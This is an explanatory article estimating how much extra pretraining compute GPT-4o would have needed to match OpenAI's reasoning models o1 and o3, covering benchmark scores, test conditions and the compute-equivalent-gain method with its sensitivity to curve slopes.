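# How large was the jump from GPT-4o to o1 and o3, measured in pretraining compute?

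## What separates o1 and o3 from GPT-4o?

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are large language models from OpenAI. A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, starts its answer immediately. OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Both write out a long stretch of intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before answering. They scored far above GPT-4o on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming.

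Before o1, a much better language model had usually required a much bigger training run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks how much computation goes into AI systems, regards the way OpenAI achieved o1's improvement as more important than the improvement itself, because it did not take much more training compute (the amount of arithmetic computers perform during training). Most of the difference between the three models comes from where OpenAI used compute.

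### Three places to spend compute

Pretraining comes first and has usually been the largest expense. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the network, which predicts the next token at every position. After each batch, an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the tokens that actually came next. The network learns whatever helps it predict, and with enough text this includes a good deal of mathematics and chemistry, even though nobody labels the proofs or chemical reactions.

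Reasoning training starts from the pretrained network. Epoch AI describes it as a stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model gets feedback on its solutions to difficult problems. Usually, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code with tests. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, so nobody needs to write out worked solutions. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, o1 learned this way to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was not working.

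Reasoning training is one kind of post-training, which covers everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including teaching it to follow instructions. GPT-4o had post-training too, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that for most language models before the autumn of 2024, pretraining took about 100 times as much compute as post-training.

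The remaining use of compute is inference, which means running the trained model to answer questions. A model is trained once, but every question requires more inference compute. The amount grows with the number of tokens the model writes, so a long chain of thought takes more compute than a short reply, and sampling 64 answers to pick the most common one takes about 64 times as much as sampling one. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes a recent shift in strategy towards using more compute for inference, after attempts to train models much larger than GPT-4 ran into difficulties.

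OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rises steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute used to answer questions in the other. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on pretraining. The two uses of compute are hard to separate, because reasoning training teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought, and the trained model then writes many more tokens per question. o1 and GPT-4o therefore differ both in their training and in how much compute they use for each answer.

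### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It handled text, images and sound in a single network. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reported that it matched GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4, on English text and code, while running twice as fast and costing developers half as much. Its reasoning was roughly at GPT-4's level, so it fairly represents what pretraining plus ordinary post-training could do in mid-2024.

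On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and published scores for the full o1, which it released on 5 December. According to the o1 system card, OpenAI's document on the model's training and safety tests (OpenAI, 2024), o1 was pretrained on public data, data from commercial partners and datasets built in-house, then trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason with a chain of thought. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to a timeline kept by the commentator Thompson (2025).

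OpenAI came closest to giving a compute figure for these models when it released o3. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both the training compute for reinforcement learning and the reasoning the model does when it answers by a further factor of ten, and that performance was still improving. It didn't give the starting amount, so nobody outside the company can calculate the total. The released o3 was also trained to use tools, such as web search and running its own Python code, which is another difference to consider when comparing its scores with GPT-4o's.

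None of these documents states a model's parameter count, number of training tokens or training compute. OpenAI's papers on GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 discussed such details at length, but as a review by freeCodeCamp points out, the 2023 GPT-4 report left out the parameter count, the training compute and the make-up of the data. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

The documents also don't specify which pretrained network o1 and o3 started from. Most observers assume it was GPT-4o's. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1, and a 2026 article in The Decoder treats it as the foundation of o1, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The best evidence from inside the company is a remark by Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, at a conference in January 2025. In the transcript that Thompson reproduces, Lightcap describes the pretrained model behind o1 as "a GPT-4 scale model", which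 gives its rough size but doesn't identify it. The identity matters somewhat because, if o3 started from a newer and better pretrained network, some of its lead over GPT-4o came from pretraining.

### How much compute went into GPT-4o

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (Filan, 2024) defines one FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. The largest training runs around the time of GPT-4o took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. People usually compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10²⁶ is one order of magnitude above 10²⁵, and 10²⁷ is two.

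When a developer publishes the details, the total is easy to work out. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters (those the network uses for any one token) times the number of training tokens, as Epoch AI puts it, and the usual constant is six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Of the six operations that training requires per parameter for each token, two are the multiplication and addition used to make a prediction, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta's openly documented Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Answering a question needs only the two prediction operations per parameter for each token.

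Neither input is public for GPT-4o, so Epoch AI estimated its training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. For each benchmark, Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It included only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because GPT-4o was probably efficient too and older, less efficient models would have raised the estimate. It then found the compute at which each curve reaches GPT-4o's score and took the median across the benchmarks. The estimate was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which happens to match the figure for Llama 3.1-405B.

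Epoch AI marks this estimate as low-precision, and a test of the method supports that label. The researchers used scores alone to estimate the compute of models for which they already knew the true figure. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate was about a third too low for Llama 3.1-405B and more than four times too high for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. In a separate breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gives GPT-4o a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the single estimate falls towards the top of that range. An error of two or three times matters little here because the proposed answers differ by several orders of magnitude.

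The table compares the estimate with figures for some other models. The GPT-3 figure comes from OpenAI's own paper. The figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the largest in Epoch AI's summary of known training runs.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4o | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 1/120 | published by OpenAI |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.55 | hardware and length of the run |
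| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1 | benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1 | parameters and tokens |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 13 | Epoch AI's estimate |

o1 and o3 have no row because Epoch AI declines to give them a number. Its curves describe models that answer without much extra computation, and a reasoning model's score owes a lot to the compute it spends on each question. Fed with o1's scores, the method would return the size of the ordinary training run that o1 *looks* like, which could be far more than OpenAI actually spent. On the actual spending, Epoch AI assumes that reasoning training added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the base model. As a way of finding out what o1 cost, then, the curves are useless. But the gap between the run a model looks like and the run it had is exactly what a multiple of pretraining compute tries to express.

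### Why pretraining compute became the yardstick

The practice of measuring models by their training compute goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper from OpenAI. It found that a model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text, followed a power law in parameters, training data and compute. For compute the exponent was about −0.05, so every tenfold increase cut the loss by roughly 11%, over many orders of magnitude. A developer could train a few small models, fit a line to their losses and have a fair idea of how a model trained with far more compute would perform. *GPT-4 Predictions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the same result to guess at GPT-4's abilities.

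Test scores change less smoothly with compute than loss does. Scores on a hard exam can stay near zero through several increases in compute and then climb quickly, and no score can exceed 100%, so Epoch AI's method uses S-shaped curves. Scores still rise with compute predictably enough for the method to be accurate to within a factor of about two. Epoch AI also attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to larger models and training runs.

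OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. According to Epoch AI, each new model used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, though the table's figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 differ by a factor of nearly 70. "One GPT generation" came to mean a hundredfold increase in compute, together with the jump in ability that people remembered from the last step. Epoch AI reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years. GPT-5, released in 2025, broke the pattern. It probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training.

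Researchers can also use compute to measure improvements that don't come from scale. Suppose a cleaner dataset or a better training method lets a model reach some level of ability with a tenth of the compute. The improvement then counts as a factor of ten, and Epoch AI multiplies that factor by the compute actually used to get what researchers call "effective compute". It counts the first reasoning models as an improvement of this kind. A given amount of compute produces more ability each year. The same Epoch AI article notes that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A multiple of GPT-4o's pretraining compute therefore has a definite size only if the hypothetical larger run uses GPT-4o's own data and methods.

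The jump can be measured by how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 or o3. People at OpenAI have used this measure themselves. In remarks that Thompson reproduces, Lightcap repeated a colleague's description of o1 as "almost like a portal to GPT-7 or GPT-8", and explained that it gave a GPT-4-scale model the effective compute of those hypothetical successors. At 100 times per generation, GPT-7 is three steps beyond GPT-4 and GPT-8 is four, so the claim, taken literally, implies a gain of between a million and a hundred million times. Lightcap named no test and showed no calculation. Epoch AI estimates the saving from reasoning techniques at roughly ten times, based on limited data, and warns that the number depends on the benchmark.

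## What gains did OpenAI report, and under what conditions?

Four tests recur in OpenAI's documents on o1 and o3: AIME for mathematics, GPQA Diamond for science, and Codeforces and SWE-bench Verified for programming. Any estimate of the gain between two models as a multiple of pretraining compute starts from their scores on a test like these, so if OpenAI tested the models differently, that difference also affects the multiple.

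### What the tests ask

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each paper has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark the answers and guessing hardly helps. There are two papers a year, so the "AIME 2024" benchmark has 30 problems. OpenAI usually reports pass@1, the average accuracy when the model gives one answer per problem. Sometimes it reports cons@64, the accuracy when the model submits the most common of 64 sampled answers.

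GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, at about the level of a PhD student in the field. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. OpenAI had people with PhDs answer the same questions and reported that o1 was the first model to outscore them.

The website Codeforces hosts live programming contests. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI simulated 12 contests held after the models' training data ended, with about 100 problems in all. The model could submit ten programs per problem and got credit if any of them passed every test. OpenAI worked out where the model's total score would have placed it among the human entrants in each contest, then found the rating that best fitted those placings. The ratings work much like chess ratings, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to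 one of finishing ahead.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. The model gets a project's code and a written report of a problem, and must produce a patch (a set of changes to the code) that fixes it. Hidden tests then check whether the patch works. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), human reviewers validated these 500 tasks because the original benchmark included vague problem statements and tests that rejected correct solutions. The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model files, tools and repeated attempts.

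### The scores

OpenAI never published all five models in one table, so the table below draws on several documents. The AIME and GPQA scores (pass@1) and Codeforces ratings for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 are from the September 2024 announcement. The SWE-bench score for GPT-4o is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, and those for o1-preview and o1 are from the o1 system card. The AIME and GPQA scores for the December 2024 preview of o3 are from the launch slides, which Willison (2024) described in *Live blog* as they appeared. For the released o3, the GPQA and SWE-bench scores are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), and the AIME and Codeforces figures are from charts OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models.

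| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces (rating) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 50.6 | 808 | 33.2 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 73.3 | 1258 | 41.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 1673 | 40.9 (later version: 48.9) |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 96.7 (probably cons@64) | 87.7 (probably cons@64) | 2724 | 71.7 |
| o3, April 2025 | 95.2 (with tools) | 83.3 (no tools) | 2706 (with tools) | 69.1 |

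The preview's SWE-bench score takes a little arithmetic. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* puts an early o3 22.8 points above o1, and 48.9 plus 22.8 is 71.7. (The same paper puts o1 8.6 points above o1-preview, but 48.9 minus 41.3 is only 7.6, so one of its figures seems to be a slip.)

Scores improved most in mathematics. GPT-4o solved about 3 of the 30 AIME problems and o1 about 22. On Codeforces, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors, o1 in the 89th and the o3 checkpoint in the 99.8th. On SWE-bench, o1 beat GPT-4o by only 8 points, and most of the improvement came with o3. Gains on GPQA also varied by subject. OpenAI reported that scores rose between GPT-4o and o1 from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, and only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology.

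### One model, several scores

GPT-4o's baseline score on AIME is uncertain. The o1 announcement gives it as 12% in the text, but the table at the end lists 9.3% for pass@1 and 13.4% for cons@64. In April 2025, OpenAI listed 13.1% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The difference between 9.3% and 13.1% is about one problem in 30, but using the higher score raises the baseline by 40%.

GPT-4o's reported GPQA scores vary partly because of how OpenAI extracted the model's answers. The April 2025 table gives GPT-4o 46.0%, below the 50.6% in the o1 announcement. According to a footnote, GPT-4o's score rises from about 46% to 54% when another model, rather than a fixed text-matching rule, picks out its final answer. The extraction method changed GPT-4.1's score by less than one point. In many of the affected cases, GPT-4o presumably gave the correct answer but not in the expected format.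 o1's lead over GPT-4o on GPQA ranges from 22 to 30 points, depending on the figure used.

o1 also changed while keeping its name. OpenAI (2024) released a new version on 17 December with further post-training, and it scored 79.2% on AIME and 48.9% on SWE-bench. The April 2025 table returns to 74.3% and 41.0%, without saying which version it describes. The Codeforces rating moved too: the slides for the o3 preview credited o1 with 1891, well above the 1673 in both the original announcement and the later paper. o3's lead over o1 is therefore either about 840 points or about 1,050.

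Those slides listed o1-preview at 56.7% and o1 at 83.3% on AIME, and o1-preview at 78.3% and o1 at 78.0% on GPQA. These are exactly the cons@64 scores from September, so o3's 96.7% on AIME and 87.7% on GPQA were probably consensus scores too. On that basis, the o3 preview beat o1 by 13 points on AIME, rather than the 22 points that a comparison with o1's pass@1 score would suggest.

### Inference budgets and tools

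OpenAI says it ran o1 at the maximal test-time compute setting unless otherwise stated, but doesn't say how many tokens that was. GPT-4o had no such setting. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how much such a setting can affect scores. These open models had reasoning training similar to o3's, and users can choose low, medium or high effort. With the same parameters, gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3% on AIME 2024 at low effort, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high.

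The same model card also lists scores with and without tools such as a Python interpreter. At low effort, tools raised the larger model's AIME 2024 score from 56.3% to 75.4%. At high effort they added less than a point, because the model was already near the maximum score. On GPQA, they added about one point at every effort level. On Codeforces at high effort, a terminal for running code raised the model's rating from 2463 to 2622.

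For the released o3, the clearest comparison is on AIME 2025, a different year's exam, where it scored 88.9% without tools and 98.4% with Python. OpenAI warned in the release announcement that results with tools should not be compared with those of models without them, since a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier. The 95.2% in the table is a score with tools, so it isn't comparable to GPT-4o's 9.3%. The results website AI Stats lists 92% for o3 on AIME 2024 without mentioning tools. That is probably the score without them, and it is the better number to compare with GPT-4o's.

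Sources conflict on whether o1 could run code. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* says that OpenAI trained o1 to write and execute code in a secure environment, and that o1 used this to check its programs. The o1 system card, published two months earlier, says that o1 does not support code execution. If the paper is right, part of o1's Codeforces lead over GPT-4o came from testing programs before submitting them. The o3 checkpoint also had a learned scoring function, which picked its ten submissions per problem from 1,162 sampled programs.

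### Scaffolds and missing tasks on SWE-bench

OpenAI describes SWE-bench performance as highly dependent on prompts and tools. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists 107 systems from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The three with GPT-4o in their names solved 24.0%, 27.0% and 32.6% of the tasks. That 8.6-point spread is larger than the 7.7-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 in OpenAI's figures.

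For o1, OpenAI used Agentless, an open-source scaffold that suits models without file-editing tools, and gave each model five tries at producing a patch for each task. According to the system card, OpenAI scored a task by the share of valid patches that passed the tests, not by the best of the five tries, and marked it as failed if no try produced a valid patch. Invalid patches therefore didn't lower a model's score on a task unless all five were invalid.

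OpenAI changed this procedure for o3. According to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the released o3 worked in an internal scaffold built for editing files and debugging over many steps, and its score is an average over four tries. OpenAI also ran only 477 of the 500 tasks, because the other 23 did not work on its infrastructure. Counting those 23 as failures would lower o3's score from 69.1% to 65.9%.

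The difference in scaffolds matters much more than the missing tasks. o3 was trained to use tools and had a scaffold that supplied them, while o1 had neither on this test. OpenAI published no results for GPT-4o or o1 in the newer scaffold, so nobody can say how much of o3's 28-point lead over o1 came from better reasoning.

o1's small gain looks less like an accident of the scaffold, because other tests of practical programming agree with it. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style coding challenges, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports a gain of 10 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview and another 3 to o1. On SWE-Lancer, which pays notional fees for real freelance jobs, OpenAI found that GPT-4o earned 32.6% of the money available and o1 earned 32.1%.

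### The preview and the released o3

On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the preview outscored the model OpenAI released four months later. The 4.4-point GPQA gap may come from consensus voting. The gap was much larger on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples. According to Willison, the preview scored 75.7% at its low-compute setting and 87.5% at its high-compute setting, while AI Stats lists 53% for the released o3 at medium effort. The two were different systems, or at least ran with very different compute budgets. The released model is the safer basis for a multiplier because OpenAI documented its effort level and usually whether it had tools.

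### Outside checks and sampling error

The preview's ARC-AGI result is also the only score from that launch that an outside body, the foundation behind the benchmark, had confirmed. Epoch AI has run some of its own tests on the models that developers could use. Its *o1* page lists a score of 95% on the hardest level of MATH, an older set of competition problems. OpenAI had reported 94.8% and later 96.4% on problems from all levels of the benchmark.

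*GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* quotes Epoch AI's independent GPQA Diamond scores of 67% for GPT-4.1 and 66% for GPT-4.1 mini, each ±3 points. OpenAI reported 66% and 65%. Epoch AI also found that the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 49%, above GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o scored below 49% in Epoch AI's run, the 50.6% in the o1 announcement may be slightly high, and 54% looks too high for ordinary grading. None of this suggests that OpenAI inflated its numbers. The larger differences come from conditions that OpenAI mostly disclosed, though often in a footnote or a separate document.

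The small size of AIME is a problem however carefully anyone runs it. If the 30 problems are a random sample of the problems the examiners might have set, the standard error of a score p on n problems is at most about

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

o1's score of 74.4% on 30 problems has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Its 95% Wilson interval, which is suited to small samples, runs from 57% to 87%. The interval is 3% to 25% for GPT-4o's score of 9.3%, and 83% to 99% for the o3 preview's score of 96.7%, or 29 problems out of 30.

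These intervals are somewhat too wide for pass@1 scores averaged over many attempts, because averaging removes the luck of a single attempt, though not the luck of which problems the examiners chose. OpenAI says its own error bars are too narrow on very small tests, because they capture the variation between attempts at the same problems but not all the variation between problems.

GPT-4o's and o1's intervals are far apart, so o1 was clearly better at this kind of mathematics. All the models were also tested on the same 30 problems, which makes the ranking more certain than the separate intervals suggest. The size of the gain is much less certain, especially because the top of GPT-4o's interval (25%) is eight times the bottom (3%). Scores on the larger tests are more precise. By the same formula, o1's margin of error is about 6 points either way on GPQA and about 4 on SWE-bench.

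### The tests in late 2026

The best models now have little room left to improve on these benchmarks. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 without tools and 85.7% on GPQA Diamond. That same month, the smaller gpt-oss model, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token, reached 98.7% on AIME 2025 with tools. Epoch AI ranked o1 first of the 86 models it tracked when o1 came out, and now ranks it 124th of 248. The best score on ARC-AGI is now 99%, compared with 31% for o1.

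GPT-4o and o1 both scored well below the maximum on all four tests, so a ceiling effect doesn't distort the comparison between them. But AIME can understate o3's improvement, because o3 solved 29 of the 30 problems and the exam had almost no room left to measure whether it could solve harder ones.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), a paper on whether models have learned SWE-bench Verified or memorised it, cites a February 2026 OpenAI post titled "Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities". According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Memorisation could have raised the scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and faulty tests could have lowered them, by amounts that may differ from model to model.

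## How is a higher score turned into a multiple of pretraining compute?

Researchers call such a multiple a compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which surveys ways to improve a language model after pretraining, such as better prompts, web browsing and fine-tuning on cleaner data. One technique might add ten points on a mathematics exam while another lowers the loss on a text-prediction task, and the raw numbers don't show which improvement is larger. So they converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect.

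Hernandez and Brown applied this idea to image recognition in 2020, before it had its name. They found that matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012 (described in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*).

### The definition

Davidson and colleagues calculate a CEG in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the technique, and measure its score.
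2. Train a model with the same compute C, add the technique, and measure the higher score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide the two: CEG = C′/C.

For o1, C is GPT-4o's training compute and C′ is the compute of an imaginary larger GPT-4o that scores as well as o1.

Step 3 is the hard one because usually nobody has trained the larger plain model. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they searched published results for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the CEG. For example, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat the 540-billion-parameter version on grade-school word problems when prompted to write out a chain of thought. Google trained both on the same number of tokens, so the compute ratio is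 540/62, or nearly 9, though the survey lists chain-of-thought prompting with a CEG above 9. Generating 100 solutions to a problem and submitting the one that a trained checker rated highest had a CEG above 26, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

A CEG measures improvement on one test. Davidson and colleagues warn that a CEG of 5 on a benchmark doesn't mean a technique is as useful overall as five times the training compute. Extra pretraining improves a model at most tasks, while learning to use a calculator improves its arithmetic.

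The CEG can also be high because larger plain models barely outscore smaller ones on a test, so that even a modest improvement is equivalent to an enormous training run. Google had given the largest PaLM too little data for its size, which made scaling look less effective and chain-of-thought prompting look better. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models from another developer, the CEG was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests, most of them less mathematical. On the eighth, the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one, and the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05.

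If no suitable pair of models exists, researchers can fit a curve to the scores of models of several sizes without the improvement, then extend it to the improved model's score. This gives a specific number. Minerva was a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers. On the MATH benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so its CEG was above 67. A straight line through PaLM's scores put the CEG at 1,700, or at 1.2 million when Minerva generated many answers to each problem and submitted the most common one. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausible and suspected that a straight line was the wrong shape.

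The CEG may also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines it as a function of compute instead of a single number, and notes that it can be undefined where a curve flattens out, because no amount of compute would reach the score. If the CEG does vary with scale, the extra compute GPT-4o would need to match o1 differs from the compute that reasoning training would save in matching GPT-4o. Estimates for o1 usually give the extra compute.

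### From an S-curve to a formula

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the curve method to o1 in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They used the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI used to estimate GPT-4o's training compute, but fitted it only to OpenAI's GPT models. The CEG is C′, the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, divided by GPT-4o's compute.

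An S-curve is easier to work with after a change of scale. If a model answers a fraction p of the questions correctly, its odds of being right are p/(1 − p), so a score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, ln(p/(1 − p)). They are 0 at a score of 50%, 1.1 at 75% and 2.2 at 90%. On this scale the standard S-curve becomes a straight line:

log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

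The slope b is the rise in log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute. Write the equation once for GPT-4o with compute C and once for the imaginary larger model with compute C′, then subtract. The constant a cancels:

difference in log-odds = b × log₁₀(C′/C)

C′/C is the CEG, so

CEG = 10^(difference in log-odds / b)

For example, OpenAI reports GPQA Diamond scores of 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1. In log-odds, these are 0.02 and 1.23, a difference of 1.20. The table shows, for several values of b, the resulting CEG and the score GPT-4o would reach with ten times as much compute.

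| Slope b | GPT-4o's score with 10 times the compute | CEG of o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 62.6% | about 280 |
| 0.8 | 69.5% | 32 |
| 1.0 | 73.6% | 16 |
| 1.26 | 78.3% | 9 |
| 1.5 | 82.1% | 6 |

### Why the slope matters so much

The slope sits in an exponent, so correcting an error in it means raising the estimate to a power, not multiplying it by a constant. If the true slope is 80% of the one used, the true CEG is the estimate raised to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25. An estimate of 10 should then have been 18, and an estimate of 1,000 should have been 5,600. If the true slope is half the one used, the true CEG is the square of the estimate, so 10 becomes 100 and 1,000 becomes a million. Large multipliers are therefore much less reliable than small ones, even if they come from equally good data.

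Gundlach and colleagues had the same problem when they measured progress in pretraining since 2012. They estimated a 3,360-fold total gain by 2023, most of it from a difference between two scaling exponents. Changing that difference by 25% in either direction moved the total between 485-fold and 35,860-fold.

The first and fourth rows of the table show the same problem for o1. The slope of 0.49 comes from Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an Epoch AI analysis of models from many developers, which found that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute beyond 10²⁴ FLOP. The slope of 1.26 is worked back from Ho and Berg's own estimate of 9x for o1 on GPQA Diamond. They used Epoch AI's test scores instead of OpenAI's, so the slope they fitted may have been a little different. The same two scores give a multiple of about 280 with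 the first slope and about 9 with the second.

Neither slope isolates the effect of compute. Denain notes that recent models such as Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperform older ones, and both are small. Models that score well with little compute flatten a line drawn through all developers' models, which raises the CEG. In the GPT family, the larger models were mostly the newer ones, which steepens the line and lowers the CEG.

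The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. Denain's slope gives a CEG of about 280 if the S-curve for GPQA starts from zero, but about 180 if it starts from 25%, the score for random guessing.

A small error in a score can also cause a large error in the CEG, because the conversion is exponential. With a slope of 1.26, lowering o1's GPQA score by its 6-point margin of error would cut its CEG from 9 to 5, and raising it by 6 points would double the CEG to 18. The same difference in points has an even larger effect when scores are near zero. Two of OpenAI's AIME scores for GPT-4o, 9.3% and 13.1%, differ by 0.39 in log-odds, which changes the CEG by a factor of 2.4 with a slope of 1.0.

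### Ho and Berg's estimates

Ho and Berg compared o1-preview, o1 at medium and high reasoning effort, and o3 at high effort with GPT-4o. Besides GPQA Diamond, they used MATH level 5 (the hardest level) and the OTIS Mock AIME. According to Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, the OTIS Mock AIME is an unofficial imitation of the AIME by students in an olympiad training programme. Its 45 problems come from three exams and are harder than those in MATH level 5.

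The CEG for o1 at high effort on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Ho and Berg put the CEG of early reasoning models across the three tests on the order of 10. OpenAI's models had a larger CEG on the Mock AIME than on MATH, though Ho and Berg had no Mock AIME score for o1 at high effort.

The baseline for these multiples is fairly strong because Epoch AI tests the chat versions of models, not the raw pretrained networks, and prompts them to reason step by step on all three tests. GPT-4o's score therefore already includes any gain from writing a short chain of thought, and o1's CEG covers only the improvement beyond that. The CEG also excludes the compute used for reasoning training, which Ho and Berg think was most likely under 20% of the base model's compute. Counting a full 20% would lower the 9x to 7.5x.

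OpenAI reported a score of 73.3% for o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI lists 50%, against 49% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With a slope of 1.26, o1-preview has a CEG of 6 on OpenAI's figures and 1.1, or practically no gain, on Epoch AI's. The 50% probably reflects a problem with that test run, because Epoch AI lists 60% for the smaller o1-mini and it would be odd for o1-preview to do so much worse.

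Ho and Berg could repeat the analysis with only one other family, Anthropic's Claude. They compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer directly or use "extended thinking" up to a chosen number of tokens. The CEGs fell between 1 (no improvement) and 100 (a whole GPT generation), with a central estimate of around 10. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. With the largest thinking budget, 64,000 tokens, the CEG was four times as high on the Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The gain was larger on MATH than on the Mock AIME, the reverse of the pattern for OpenAI's models, but with so few models to fit, this could easily be noise.

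### Was it bigger than the Transformer?

Ho and Berg suggest that, at least on these tests, a gain of about 10x is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design that GPT models use. Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's CEG at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. To get this estimate, they fitted a scaling law to about 230 language models, roughly half of them Transformers, and calculated how much less compute a Transformer needs to reach the same loss.

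Later evidence weakens the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It was about 8x at the weaker of two performance levels and 29x at the stronger. They extrapolated it to about 77x at 2017 compute budgets, and for 2023 they put the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers at 352x. The 2023 figure relies on extrapolating far beyond anything they trained, but even the 29x, which needed much less extrapolation, is three times Ho and Berg's central estimate.

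The two gains also aren't quite comparable, because researchers measured the Transformer's gain by how well it predicts ordinary text, and o1's by how well it answers exam questions of a kind that suits reasoning training. Ho and Berg themselves mention some tests on which reasoning models barely improved.

### Which model should o1 and o3 be compared with?

A CEG is supposed to compare a model with and without one technique, but OpenAI hasn't named the base model of either o1 or o3. GPT-4o is a reasonable guess for o1. It is a much less certain guess for o3, and Ho and Berg call GPT-4o and o3 the most speculative of their pairs, because o3 may well have started from GPT-4.1.

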